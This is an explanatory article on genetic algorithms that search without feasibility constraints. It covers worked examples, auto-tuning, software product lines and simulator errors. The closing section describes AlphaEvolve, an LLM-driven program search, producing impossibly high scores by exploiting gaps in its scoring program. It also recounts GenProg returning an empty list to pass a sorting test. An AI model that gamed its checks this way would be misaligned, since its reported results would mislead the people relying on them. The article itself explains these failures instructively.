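# Genetic algorithms without feasibility constraints and the impossible combinations they produce

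## Genetic algorithms, fitness scores and feasible candidates

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on biological evolution. It starts from a population of random trial solutions, scores each one, and builds the next population by mixing and slightly altering the solutions that scored well. Mitchell (1995) recounts in *Genetic Algorithms* that John Holland first described the method in the 1960s and developed it with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Holland wanted to understand adaptation in nature, but most later users have wanted to optimise something, such as the layout of a circuit or the order of jobs in a workshop. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) reviews later work on the design of proteins, investment portfolios and neural networks.

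Genetic algorithms are appealing largely because the user only has to supply a way of writing solutions down and a way of scoring them. They need no derivatives and can work on problems whose structure nobody understands well. But if neither the score nor the range of allowed inputs reflects some fact about the world, that fact has no influence on the search, and the best-scoring result may be something that cannot exist, such as an 18-year-old with 50 years of work experience.

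A candidate is one complete setting of the inputs that the search can propose and score. A feature combination is the set of values that several inputs take together in one candidate. A combination can be impossible even when each value is possible on its own. For example, a person can be eighteen years old or have fifty years of work experience, but not both at once.

### The loop, step by step

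The user first chooses an encoding, a format for writing down candidates. Mitchell gives the example of a robot that must get from a room's entrance to its exit in at most 100 moves. Each move (forward, backward, left or right) takes two binary digits, so a string of 200 digits describes a whole route. The user also needs a fitness function, which gives each candidate the score used for selection. In this example, a route's fitness is higher the closer the robot ends up to the exit.

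Vié and colleagues illustrate a full cycle with a much smaller case. The candidates are strings of three binary digits, and fitness is the number of ones, so the best string is 111. A random initial population might be 010, 101 and 000, with fitness 1, 2 and 0.

Selection comes next. In the common "roulette-wheel" method, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total fitness. On the raw scores, 000 would have no chance. Vié and colleagues also describe an adjusted fitness, equal to 1/(1 + d), where d is the shortfall from the highest possible score. The three strings then have adjusted fitness 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, and their chances at each draw are about 31, 46 and 23 per cent. In other methods, candidates compete in small tournaments and the winners become parents. Many users also add elitism, which copies the best current candidate unchanged into the next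 generation. The choice of method affects how strongly selection favours the leaders, which in every method are the candidates with the highest fitness.

Suppose the draw picks 010 and 101. One-point crossover cuts both strings at the same randomly chosen place and swaps everything after the cut. If the cut is after the first digit, the children are 001 and 110. Mutation then flips individual digits at random, usually with a very small probability (Mitchell mentions 0.001 per digit). If it flips the last digit of 110, the result is 111, the optimum.

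Mitchell's standard version repeats these operations until there are as many children as candidates in the old population. The children then replace the old population, and the cycle starts again. The same parent can reproduce several times, and some pairs skip crossover and pass on exact copies of themselves. A typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations, or more. The search usually stops after a fixed number of generations, because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't be sure the search has found it.

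This loop never tests whether a candidate could exist. It only limits each input to a range. Eiben and Smith (2011) explain in *Constraint handling*, a set of lecture slides for their textbook, that standard mutation may replace a value only with another from the same input's range. Standard crossover gives the child, for each input, one parent's value or, where inputs are continuous, a value between the two. Both rules keep each value within its range, but neither ensures that the values fit together. Two acceptable parents can therefore have an unacceptable child, which is why the tutorial *Evolutionary Algorithms and Constraint Satisfaction* describes mutation and recombination as "blind" to constraints.

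### The search space and the feasible set

The user can supply what the loop lacks by stating constraints, which are conditions that a candidate must meet whatever its fitness. The general problem is then:

maximise f(x)

subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j, and hₖ(x) = 0 for every k, with x in S.

Here x is a candidate, f is the fitness function and S is the search space, meaning every combination of allowed input values. The functions gⱼ express inequality constraints. For example, a rule that a design may cost at most 500 becomes "cost minus 500 is at most 0". The functions hₖ express equations, such as the rule that the shares of a portfolio must add up to 1. *Analyzing Design Principles for Competitive Evolution Strategies in Constrained Search Spaces* (Hellwig and Beyer, 2024) states the same problem as a minimisation, which is equivalent because maximising f is the same as minimising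 −f. A candidate that meets all the constraints is feasible, and any other candidate is infeasible. The feasible candidates form the feasible set, a part of S that may be large, tiny or empty.

Hellwig and Beyer call the ranges of single inputs "box constraints", while Eiben and Smith insist that a range only defines the input and is not a constraint. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because Hellwig and Beyer also build the ranges into S and leave them out of the list of gⱼ and hₖ.

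What does matter is that the user decides where the search space ends. Eiben and Smith illustrate this with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a number of cities. If a candidate is any list of n cities, the problem needs a constraint that no city appears twice. If a candidate is by definition an ordering of the n cities, that constraint disappears. The difference in size is considerable: with ten cities there are ten billion lists but only 3,628,800 orderings, so fewer than one list in 2,700 is a tour. (Ordinary crossover does not respect the second definition, so the smaller space needs special operators.)

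It is often useful to know by how much a candidate fails. The constraint violation is a number that is zero for a feasible candidate and grows as the candidate moves further outside the rules. In its simplest form it is

v(x) = Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ(x)) + Σₖ |hₖ(x)|.

An inequality adds to the total violation only when a candidate breaks it, and the amount added is the size of the excess. Because a numerical search almost never satisfies an equation exactly, Hellwig and Beyer treat an equation as satisfied when the error is at most 0.0001. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026), which presents a related evolutionary method, uses the same tolerance but divides the sum by the number of constraints and counts only the part of an equation's error that exceeds the tolerance. Both measures depend on the units of the constraints. A breach of 2 years counts as 24 if the rule is written in months, and this choice of unit can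 determine which constraint dominates the sum. Yes-or-no rules have no natural size of breach, so the simplest measure for them is the number of rules a candidate breaks.

A candidate is feasible if it satisfies the constraints that someone has written down. With no constraints, every candidate in the search space is feasible, including an 18-year-old with 50 years of work. SAS's *Handling Constraints*, part of the manual for a statistics package, lists suitable encodings, repair and penalties as remedies, but each requires the user to state the rule in some form.

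### Why a combination may be unacceptable

Statisticians who check records for errors face a similar task. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) describes a collection of "edit rules" that together define which records are admissible, much as constraints define a feasible set. Van der Loo and de Jonge (2020), in *Data Validation*, give examples of increasing scope: a weight cannot be negative, a man cannot be pregnant, and a mother cannot be younger than her child. Limiting the range of each input enforces only the first of these rules.

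There are four reasons to reject a combination. The first is that its values logically contradict each other, given what the terms mean. Umesh, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving logical and functional dependencies in synthetic tabular data*, give the example of a pregnant male. This is a contradiction if "male" in the record means a sex that cannot bear children, but not if it means a gender identity, since some trans men become pregnant.

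Physics rules out other combinations. A solid cubic metre of steel cannot have a mass of 100 kilograms, although each value is ordinary on its own. A third group violates the order of events, such as a person completing a doctorate before starting school. Hu, Akande and Wang (2020), in *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R Package NPBayesImputeCat*, mention a son older than his biological father.

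The remaining reason is that no real person, or almost none, has the combination, although nothing prevents it. Such a candidate is implausible. A candidate is impossible only if it violates logic, physics or the order of events, whether or not anyone has stated the constraint.

In practice people treat some rare combinations as impossible, sometimes on purpose. In *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*, a study of how to generate artificial populations for transport models, Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2019) note that modellers may assume that children under 15 have no income. They acknowledge that this is a convenient simplification, since such an income is not strictly impossible. Hu and colleagues go further in their worked example, giving eight combinations a probability of zero because none appeared in the 2016 American Community Survey data that served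 as their population. One of the eight is a 17-year-old with a bachelor's degree, although a few 17-year-olds do hold one.

A combination's absence from a sample is weak evidence that it is impossible. Statisticians call an empty cell in a table a structural zero if the combination cannot occur, and a random or sampling zero if it could have occurred but did not. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates how common sampling zeros can be. The full population in that study contained 264,005 distinct combinations of attributes, and the sample contained 30,820 of them, or 11.67 per cent. Nearly 44 per cent of the records in the population had a combination that the sample lacked, so a rule that treated unsampled combinations as impossible would have rejected all of these records.

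The definition of logical dependency in Umesh and colleagues has the same problem. They infer a dependency when some value in one column never occurs with a given value in another. Their four-row example contains no pregnant man, but it also contains no tuberculosis patient who is not pregnant. Distinguishing the impossible combination from the one missing by chance requires knowledge from outside the table. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, checked artificial cancer records against both outside knowledge and observed data. One check used anatomy to exclude cancers of the genital organs in patients of the wrong sex. Another flagged any patient whose age lay outside the range observed for that diagnosis in the real records, which would include a possible patient just one year older than the oldest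 on record.

### A worked example: age, schooling and work

In a small invented example, each candidate is a profile of a person with three inputs in whole years: age A, from 18 to 70; schooling S, from 0 to 20; and work W, from 0 to 50. The genetic algorithm searches over the values of these inputs. This differs from feature selection, where a genetic algorithm chooses which inputs a prediction model should use and each candidate is a list of inputs rather than a description of a person.

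The single constraint is that the years must fit into the life:

A ≥ 6 + S + W, or in the standard form, g = 6 + S + W − A ≤ 0.

The inequality assumes that school starts at 6 and that work follows school. The idea comes from labour economics. Mincer (1974), in *The Human Capital Earnings Function*, had census data without a record of work experience, so he estimated experience as current age minus years of schooling minus age at the start of school. He used an equation because he assumed continuous work, whereas the inequality allows for years out of work.

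IZA World of Labor's *Estimating the return to schooling using the Mincer equation* points out that late school starts and repeated years make such estimates inexact, and many people work while they study. A real career may break the rule by a year or two, even though the example treats any breach as impossible.

The fitness function is f = 2S + W − 0.5A. It rewards schooling and work and takes off half a point for each year of age. This is a toy, not any employer's or lender's formula, and its only merit is that a reader can check every result by hand. Four profiles show how fitness and constraint violation come apart:

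| Age A | Schooling S | Work W | Fitness f | Violation in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 8 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 16 | 10 | 27 | 2 |
| 70 | 20 | 44 | 49 | 0 |
| 18 | 20 | 50 | 81 | 58 |

The search space holds 53 × 21 × 51 = 56,763 profiles, of which 31,801, or about 56 per cent, are feasible. The best feasible profile is the 70-year-old, with a fitness of 49. The best profile in the whole search space is the 18-year-old, with a fitness of 81, and each of its three values is within its allowed range. The second 30-year-old differs from the first only in having two more years of work, which adds two points of fitness and two years of constraint violation. Many people who worked their way through university resemble that second profile. The 18-year-old would remain impossible even if the assumptions about school and work were relaxed, because that person would have to have started work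 32 years before birth.

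## How recombination and mutation produce impossible combinations

Two possible profiles can produce an impossible one in a single crossover. Take two people from the worked example, written as (age, schooling, work). The first, (24, 16, 2), is a recent graduate. The second, (60, 10, 40), left school early and has worked for forty years. Both obey the rule that a person must be at least 6 + schooling + work years old. One-point crossover after the first value swaps their histories and leaves their ages in place:

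| Profile | Role | Fitness | Age the history requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 16, 2) | parent | 22 | 24 |
| (60, 10, 40) | parent | 30 | 56 |
| (24, 10, 40) | child | 48 | 56 |
| (60, 16, 2) | child | 4 | 24 |

The first child is 24 years old but has a history that would take 56 years. It also has the highest fitness of the four. After the children replace their parents, roulette-wheel selection between the two would pick the impossible child 12 times out of 13.

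Crossover alone is not biased towards impossible profiles. It gave one child 32 years too many and the other 36 years to spare. Because this fitness function is a sum, crossover only moves terms between candidates, so one child gains the fitness that the other loses. The parents' combined fitness is 52, and so is the children's. Selection then keeps the fitter child. The only other possible cut, after the second value, has the same effect. It produces (24, 16, 40), with a fitness of 60 and a history that requires an age of 62, and a feasible sibling with a fitness of −8.

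Mutation can do the same without a second parent. The 24-year-old graduate has no unused years under the rule. Of the 122 ways to replace one of the three values with another from its range, 58 raise the fitness and are all impossible, while the other 64 lower it and are all feasible. This happens because an extra year of schooling, an extra year of work and a year off the age each raise the score, and each also moves the profile a year closer to the limit or a year further past it. If the score instead rose with age and fell with work, selection would move profiles away from the limit, and the missing rule would do no harm. The missing rule causes trouble when the score rewards what the constraint limits, which is often the case because constraints tend to limit things that people want more of.

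If a child takes all the inputs that a constraint links from the same feasible parent, the constraint still holds, so a cut can break it only by falling between those inputs. Only one of the many possible cuts in a long candidate can break a constraint on two neighbouring inputs, but any of them can break a constraint on the first and last inputs.

### Where the search ends

The fitness function in the example adds up separate contributions, one for each input. In general such a score has the form

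f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

If the search space contains every combination of allowed values, each input can take its own best value whatever the others do. The highest possible total is then the sum of the highest contributions:

max f(x) = max f₁(x₁) + max f₂(x₂) + … + max fₙ(xₙ).

The 18-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 50 years of work has the highest fitness in the example, 81, because the fitness sum does not account for whether a person could have these values together. Each contribution to the sum only rises or only falls across its range, so its best value is at one end, and the optimum is a corner of the search space.

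Nothing prevents mutation from further raising the fitness of the impossible child (24, 10, 40). Lowering the age to 18 raises the fitness from 48 to 51, increasing schooling to 20 then brings it to 71, and increasing work to 50 brings it to 81. Each change is a single mutation, and the three can occur in any order without lowering the fitness.

With the rule in force, the inputs compete for the same years. It pays to fill all the available time with work, up to the limit of 50 years, so W = A − 6 − S. Substituting this into the fitness function gives

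f = 2S + (A − 6 − S) − 0.5A = S + 0.5A − 6.

With the rule in place, age counts in a profile's favour. Each further year still subtracts half a point, but it allows another year of work, which adds a whole point. The best feasible profile is therefore the 70-year-old with the most schooling, with a fitness of 49. Leaving out the rule overstates the best attainable score by 32 points and makes age appear to be a disadvantage. The search can go wrong even without reaching the extreme corner, because exactly 6,200 profiles in the search space score above 49 and all of them are impossible.

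A score does not have to be a sum for this to happen. It is enough that the better direction for each input stays the same whatever values the others have. A score can avoid the problem if it has a term that ties the inputs together in the right way, such as a deduction for years of work that do not fit the age, but a term like that is the missing constraint in another form. (Scores learned from data bring errors of their own, which can create further false peaks.)

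### Why limits on each input do not help

Narrowing the ranges of age, schooling and work history can't remove every impossible profile without also removing many feasible ones, because ranges limit each variable separately and feasibility depends on all three together. To exclude every impossible profile, the minimum age must be at least 6 plus the maximum years of schooling plus the maximum years of work. If the ranges include 18-year-olds, they can allow only 12 years of schooling and work combined, which excludes most adults' careers. To include the best feasible profile, they must allow 20 years of schooling and 44 of work, which makes the minimum age 70.

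The same difficulty arises in auto-tuning, the automatic search for the settings that make a program run fastest on given hardware. Graphics processors run many small tasks, called threads, in rectangular blocks whose width and height the programmer chooses. Willemsen, Heldens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constraint-aware Optimization in Auto-Tuning* that a block typically needs at least 32 threads to keep the processor busy and that the hardware typically allows at most 1,024. These limits apply to the block's width multiplied by its height. A sample definition in *Efficient Construction of Large Search Spaces for Auto-Tuning*, by Willemsen, van Nieuwpoort and van Werkhoven (2025), offers 37 widths, from 1 to 1,024, and six heights, from 1 to 32. Only 78 of the 222 combinations satisfy the constraint, but removing any width or height from the list would also remove valid blocks.

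Crossover fails here just as it did with the profiles. A block of 1,024 by 1 and a block of 32 by 32 both have 1,024 threads. Swapping their heights gives one block with 32 threads, which is valid, and one with 32,768, which no such processor can run. The fitness of a setting is its measured speed, and a program that cannot run has no speed to measure. Unlike the 24-year-old with 40 years of work, the impossible block therefore cannot win the search and only wastes effort.

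### How feasible candidates become scarce

Suppose a random candidate meets each constraint independently with probability 0.9. Its chance of meeting all m constraints is then 0.9ᵐ. That is about one in three for ten constraints, one in 194 for 50, and one in 38,000 for 100.

Real constraints are rarely independent because they usually share inputs. If they tend to fail on the same candidates, more candidates pass than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, the same tenth of the candidates breaks all 100 constraints, and 90 per cent still pass. If the constraints tend to fail on different candidates, fewer pass than predicted, and ten constraints that each reject a different tenth leave none. The number of constraints and their separate failure rates therefore do not determine the feasible share of the search space, which can only be found by counting or sampling.

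Khoshoo, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Design of Electric Machine with Efficient Handling of Constraints*, generated 10,000 random motor designs by varying ten dimensions of the 2010 Toyota Prius motor by up to 20 per cent either way. Of these designs, 69.7 per cent broke at least one of ten geometric constraints, even though all of them were fairly close to a working motor.

One of the constraints keeps the corner of a magnet at least a millimetre inside the edge of the rotor, the part that turns. The corner's position depends on the magnet's width, its angle and the depth of metal above it. According to the study's formulas, changing the original motor to use either the widest allowed magnet or the shallowest allowed depth of metal leaves the corner inside the rotor, but less than a millimetre from the edge. Making both changes puts the corner about 1.4 millimetres outside the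 rotor. The gap between the rotor and the stationary part around it is only 0.75 millimetres, so the magnet would overlap the stationary part.

The failure rates also give a rough test of whether the constraints fail independently. Random designs broke the two hardest constraints 36.28 and 31.43 per cent of the time and the fourth hardest 20.25 per cent, so the rate for the third must be at least 20.25 per cent. If failures on these four were independent, less than 28 per cent of designs would satisfy all four. In fact, 30.3 per cent satisfied all ten constraints, so the failures overlapped somewhat more than independence would predict. Three of the ten constraints ruled out no designs. Khoshoo and colleagues warn that wider ranges would probably raise the infeasible share.

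These figures describe random designs, such as those in a first population. Later generations can do better because children inherit groups of values that already fit together. The same team ran NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives, on the motor with its constraints but without any repair. Of the 7,500 designs the algorithm evaluated, 5,446 (73 per cent) were feasible. That is well above the random share, but more than a quarter of the designs still could not be built.

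Exact counts exist for smaller discrete problems. Willemsen and colleagues listed every valid setting ("valid" is the software term for feasible) in eight auto-tuning problems in their 2025 study:

| Program | Inputs | Constraints | All combinations | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio astronomy signals | 8 | 3 | 22,272 | 11,130 | 49.973% |
| Matrix multiplication | 17 | 8 | 663,552 | 116,928 | 17.622% |
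| Air flow simulation | 13 | 8 | 1,166,400 | 138,600 | 11.883% |
| Record matching, small | 20 | 14 | 36,864 | 1,200 | 3.255% |
| Microscope image fusion | 10 | 4 | 9,732,096 | 294,000 | 3.021% |
| Chip temperature simulation | 11 | 5 | 22,200,000 | 349,853 | 1.576% |
| Record matching, medium | 20 | 14 | 9,437,184 | 10,800 | 0.114% |
| Record matching, large | 20 | 14 | 2,415,919,104 | 48,720 | 0.002% |

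The number of constraints does not reliably predict the share of combinations that are valid. Five constraints leave 1.6 per cent of the temperature settings valid, while eight leave almost 18 per cent of the matrix multiplication settings valid. Across the three record-matching problems, the number of constraints stays at 14 and only the number of values per input grows, from at most three to at most eight. The number of valid settings rises about fortyfold, but the total number of combinations rises 65,536-fold, so a combination chosen at random is much less likely to be valid.

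Sparse search spaces, where only a small share of settings are valid, are especially hard for genetic algorithms. In a 2026 study, Willemsen and colleagues compared four evolutionary algorithms with and without constraint information, on four programs and six graphics processors. On their scale, random search among valid settings scores 0 and finding the optimum at once scores 1. Constraint information raised the genetic algorithm's score by 0.801, the largest gain of the four, and the gains were greatest in the sparsest spaces. Half of all settings are valid for the radio astronomy program, but even there, on one processor, the genetic algorithm without constraint information did little better than random search among valid settings for the first half of the run.

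### Feature models and software product lines

Yes-or-no choices can be far more restrictive. A software product line is a family of related programs that share a core and differ in their features, and a feature model defines which features can go together. In the formal definition in *How Low Can We Go?* (2025), a configuration switches every feature on or off, and it is valid if it satisfies every logical clause in a list.

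*Combining Multi-Objective Search and Constraint Solving for Configuring Large Software Product Lines* (Henard, Papadakis and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a graphics editor that has nine features. The editor itself, drawing, selection and rendering must be present. Selection needs at least one of two methods, rectangular or by colour. Rendering must be either black-and-white or colour, but not both. Colour rendering and selection by colour both require the colour palette, which excludes black-and-white rendering. Written as clauses, these rules make 18 constraints.

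Nine switches have 512 possible settings, of which four are valid. One is a black-and-white editor with rectangular selection. The other three are colour editors with the palette and one or both of the selection methods. If the 18 clauses were independent, about 2.6 of the 512 settings would satisfy them all on average, so here too the overlap between clauses slightly increases the number of valid settings.

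Crossing the black-and-white editor with the fullest colour editor never produces a new valid product. With the features in Henard and colleagues' order, there are eight places to cut. Three of the cuts return copies of the parents. Each of the other five produces two invalid children, such as a colour editor without a palette and a black-and-white editor with one. In the age example, one child was feasible. Mutation rarely produces a valid product either. Of the 36 ways to flip one switch in one of the four valid editors, 32 break a rule, and none of the four exceptions involves the black-and-white editor. A search must change three switches at once to get from that editor to any other valid product.

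Real product lines are much larger. Even a modest one, the web application generator JHipster, has a feature model with 45 variables and just over 26,000 valid configurations, according to *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025). Since 45 on/off variables have some 35 trillion possible settings, fewer than one in a billion is valid. In *"Sampling" as a Baseline Optimizer for Search-based Software Engineering*, Chen, Nair and colleagues (2016) found a higher share in a heavily constrained product line, where three of 10,000 random candidates met the constraints. They call a model highly constrained if more than half of random candidates fail, and even for the motor, well over half do.

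Henard and colleagues worked with five operating systems, ranging from eCos (1,244 features and 3,146 constraints) to a 2008 version of Linux (6,888 features and 343,944 constraints). They switched features on and off at random for 30 minutes and obtained 57,303,105 configurations across the five systems, none of them valid. If even one configuration in 19 million were valid, a sample of that size would very probably have contained at least one. Linux has since grown. *How Configurable is Linux?* (Kuiter, Sundermann and colleagues, 2024) includes a previously published count of 14,817 features for a 2020 version.

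Henard and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which Sayyad and colleagues ran two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-II and IBEA, for 30 minutes without a valid configuration in the starting population, and neither algorithm found one. The Linux figures suggest why. There are about 50 constraints for every feature, and nearly all constraints link at least two features, so an average feature takes part in roughly a hundred. Flipping a feature to satisfy one constraint can easily break another.

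A valid starting member helps, but not always enough. Henard and colleagues gave IBEA one for each system and ran it 30 times. In the median run on FreeBSD, it still ended the half hour with no valid configuration to show. (Their own remedy hands some invalid configurations to a logic solver, which completes them correctly.)

The Linux runs also show the conflict between score and constraint on a realistic scale. IBEA had five objectives: fewer broken constraints, more features, more previously used features, fewer known defects and lower cost. Henard and colleagues grouped its best solutions by how many constraints they broke and measured how well each group met the objectives together. This measure fell almost linearly as the number of broken constraints fell, and was close to zero for configurations that broke none.

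## Fitness functions and simulators that leave out what experts take for granted

The software and hardware examples above had written rules. In many other problems, nobody has written down the decisive rule because the people who set up the search didn't imagine a candidate that would break it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolutionary programs surprised them. It contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions, so it shows how such failures happen but gives little idea of how often.

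### Conditions too obvious to write down

One story concerns lens systems for instruments such as cameras and telescopes. An earlier study using a different kind of optimisation program had identified two families of designs as probably optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues then evolved a design that outperformed both by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

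Any lens maker would assume a limit on thickness, which can be written as a one-line constraint such as "thickness minus 0.1 metres is at most 0". Without that line, the design with 20 metres of glass was feasible in the technical sense that it satisfied every stated constraint. It was also physically possible, but useless to anyone who wanted a camera.

In the second story, William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The fitness function was the physicists' own model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had tested thoroughly. The genetic algorithm returned very low-energy arrangements in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had not covered that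 case.

The missing condition is a minimum distance between every two atoms. For 60 atoms that makes 1,770 inequalities, all of the same form.

A model can be reliable in ordinary use and still have a gap like this. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms, illustrates how (the physicists' model may have looked quite different). With one choice of constants it reads

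E(r) = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶.

Here r is the distance between the atoms, in units that put the normal, stable distance at r = 1, where the energy is −1. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. Pushing the atoms together raises the energy, as it should, to about 1,700 at r = 0.3. At shorter distances the attraction term outweighs the repulsion term, and the energy falls to −89 at r = 0.25 and nearly −2 million at r = 0.1. A simulation that moves atoms gradually would almost never get past the barrier at r = 0.3, so its users might never see these low energies. A genetic algorithm can reach them without crossing the barrier, because a single mutation can put one atom on top of another.

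In the third story, Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. The search produced layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. But the layouts were chaotic piles of angular blocks, and an expert who looked at them said they could not be a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

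This condition is much harder to supply. Different arrangements of rock can return similar echoes, and the criterion was based only on the waves. A geologist uses knowledge of the structures rock tends to form to narrow the choice, but there is no obvious way to express that knowledge as a formula. The layouts were implausible, though nobody showed that they were impossible.

Lehman and colleagues say that in all three cases, the experts had not thought to exclude these solutions because they found them so ridiculous. The missing knowledge can also be elementary. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a sorting program with a bug. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing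 out of order.

### Why one correction may not be enough

The physicists in the carbon project changed their model so that atoms could no longer coincide, and the team reran the search. The new search also found excellent energies, this time by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

A correction removes some impossible candidates, but the search still favours any that remain if they score higher than every possible one. With the Buckingham formula, for example, a minimum distance between atoms prevents them from collapsing to a point. But each additional neighbour at the normal distance still lowers the total energy, so the search can place twelve atoms around a carbon atom, as many as equal spheres allow, although carbon normally bonds with at most four.

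The age example shows the same process in numbers. Suppose that the user does not think of the full rule, that age must be at least 6 + schooling + work, and instead replaces the current rule with a stricter one whenever the winner looks absurd:

| Rule in force | Best profile (age, schooling, work) | Fitness | Violation of the full rule in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (18, 20, 50) | 81 | 58 |
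| Years of work cannot exceed age | (50, 20, 50) | 65 | 26 |
| No work before age 6 | (56, 20, 50) | 62 | 20 |
| No work before age 18 | (68, 20, 50) | 56 | 8 |
| The full rule | (70, 20, 44) | 49 | 0 |

The 50-year-old would have had to start work at birth. The 56-year-old would have had to start at six while also attending school for 20 years. The 68-year-old's profile looks almost ordinary, and a user could easily accept it without adding up the years. The errors in this example get harder to spot as the corrections proceed. The ban on work before 18 also excludes people who could exist, such as a 60-year-old who left school at 16 and has worked ever since.

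Peter Krcah had a similar experience when he evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some now scored almost ten times better. These creatures were physically possible, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, but instead of jumping they toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

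Corrections can also succeed. GenProg produced several other useless programs that received perfect scores, and in every case its users eventually obtained proper repairs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour. Corrections probably work best when there are few gaps and a person can quickly recognise a bad top-scoring solution.

### Errors in the simulator

Users often rely on a simulator to enforce the laws of physics and have the fitness function measure only the result. An error in the simulator then has the same effect as a missing constraint.

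In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks to move their joints. His simulator advanced time in small steps by Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for typical movements, but errors accumulate when something moves fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors added energy that drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

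A weight on a spring shows why fast movement matters so much. Without friction a real weight keeps its energy for ever. Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (hω)²,

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. Take steps of 0.01 seconds. A weight with ω = 1, which completes a swing about every six seconds, gains some 10 per cent in energy over ten seconds. A weight that swings ten times as fast ends the same ten seconds with about 21,000 times its original energy. A fitness function that rewards speed will favour the second kind of movement, even though the simulator is nearly right about the first.

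Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different error. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims fixed such errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

In a later project, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator whose accuracy depended on the robot's design. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a handful of cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The force that pushed them back out moved the robot along. The team raised the minimum robot size, damped contact with the ground and changed the rule for setting the time step.

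Robert Feldt's simulator failed when numbers became very large. In 1997 he evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but he had nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

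The cause was numeric overflow. A number too big for its place in memory can roll over to zero. Sixteen binary digits can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest gives 0. Some of Feldt's brakes applied so much force that the simulator recorded zero force, and therefore no stress on the pilot. According to Lehman and colleagues, the episode led Feldt to propose using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

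An engineer who simulates one sensible design will probably never meet errors of this kind. A genetic algorithm tries thousands of designs and keeps those with high scores. An error that lowers a candidate's score soon disappears along with the candidate, but an error that raises the score spreads through the population. (Models trained on data have errors that selection can amplify in the same way.)

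### Constraints that the program checks only in places

A correctly stated constraint can also fail if the program checks only part of it. The clearest recent examples come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, writes the mutations, and the user supplies a scoring program as the fitness function. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The evolved programs usually searched for a mathematical object, and each program's fitness was the score of the best object it found in a fixed time.

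The team repeatedly saw high scores that came from flaws in the scoring. One flaw was that the scoring program tested conditions that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, only at separate points.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 at x = 0, is never negative, and has the lowest possible average. The candidates have the form

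f(x) = c + (1 − c) cos(2πnx),

where n is a whole number from 1 to 100 and c is at most 1. The average of f is c and its lowest value is 2c − 1. It therefore stays at or above zero only if c is at least 0.5, and the best legitimate average is 0.5.

If the program tests only the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a wave with n = 10 completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring test points, so f equals 1 at all of them for any value of c. A candidate with c = −10 therefore passes the test, even though the function's average is −10 and it falls to −21 midway between the test points.

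An average of −10 is an obvious mistake, because a function that is never negative cannot have a negative average. Other errors are harder to notice. With n = 2, the test points narrowly miss the bottom of the wave, so the program accepts values of c down to about 0.447. At that value the function dips to about −0.106 in two places, but an average of 0.447 would not look suspicious to anyone unsure of the right answer. With a finer grid of 21 points, the program rejects the bad functions with n = 10 but accepts those with n = 20.

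Georgiev and colleagues had this trouble with the first problem they attempted. Their scoring program estimated integrals numerically from a limited number of function values, and they let AlphaEvolve generate any function. Sooner or later it always produced a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. They would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, because these can't vary between the sampled points in ways the program would miss.

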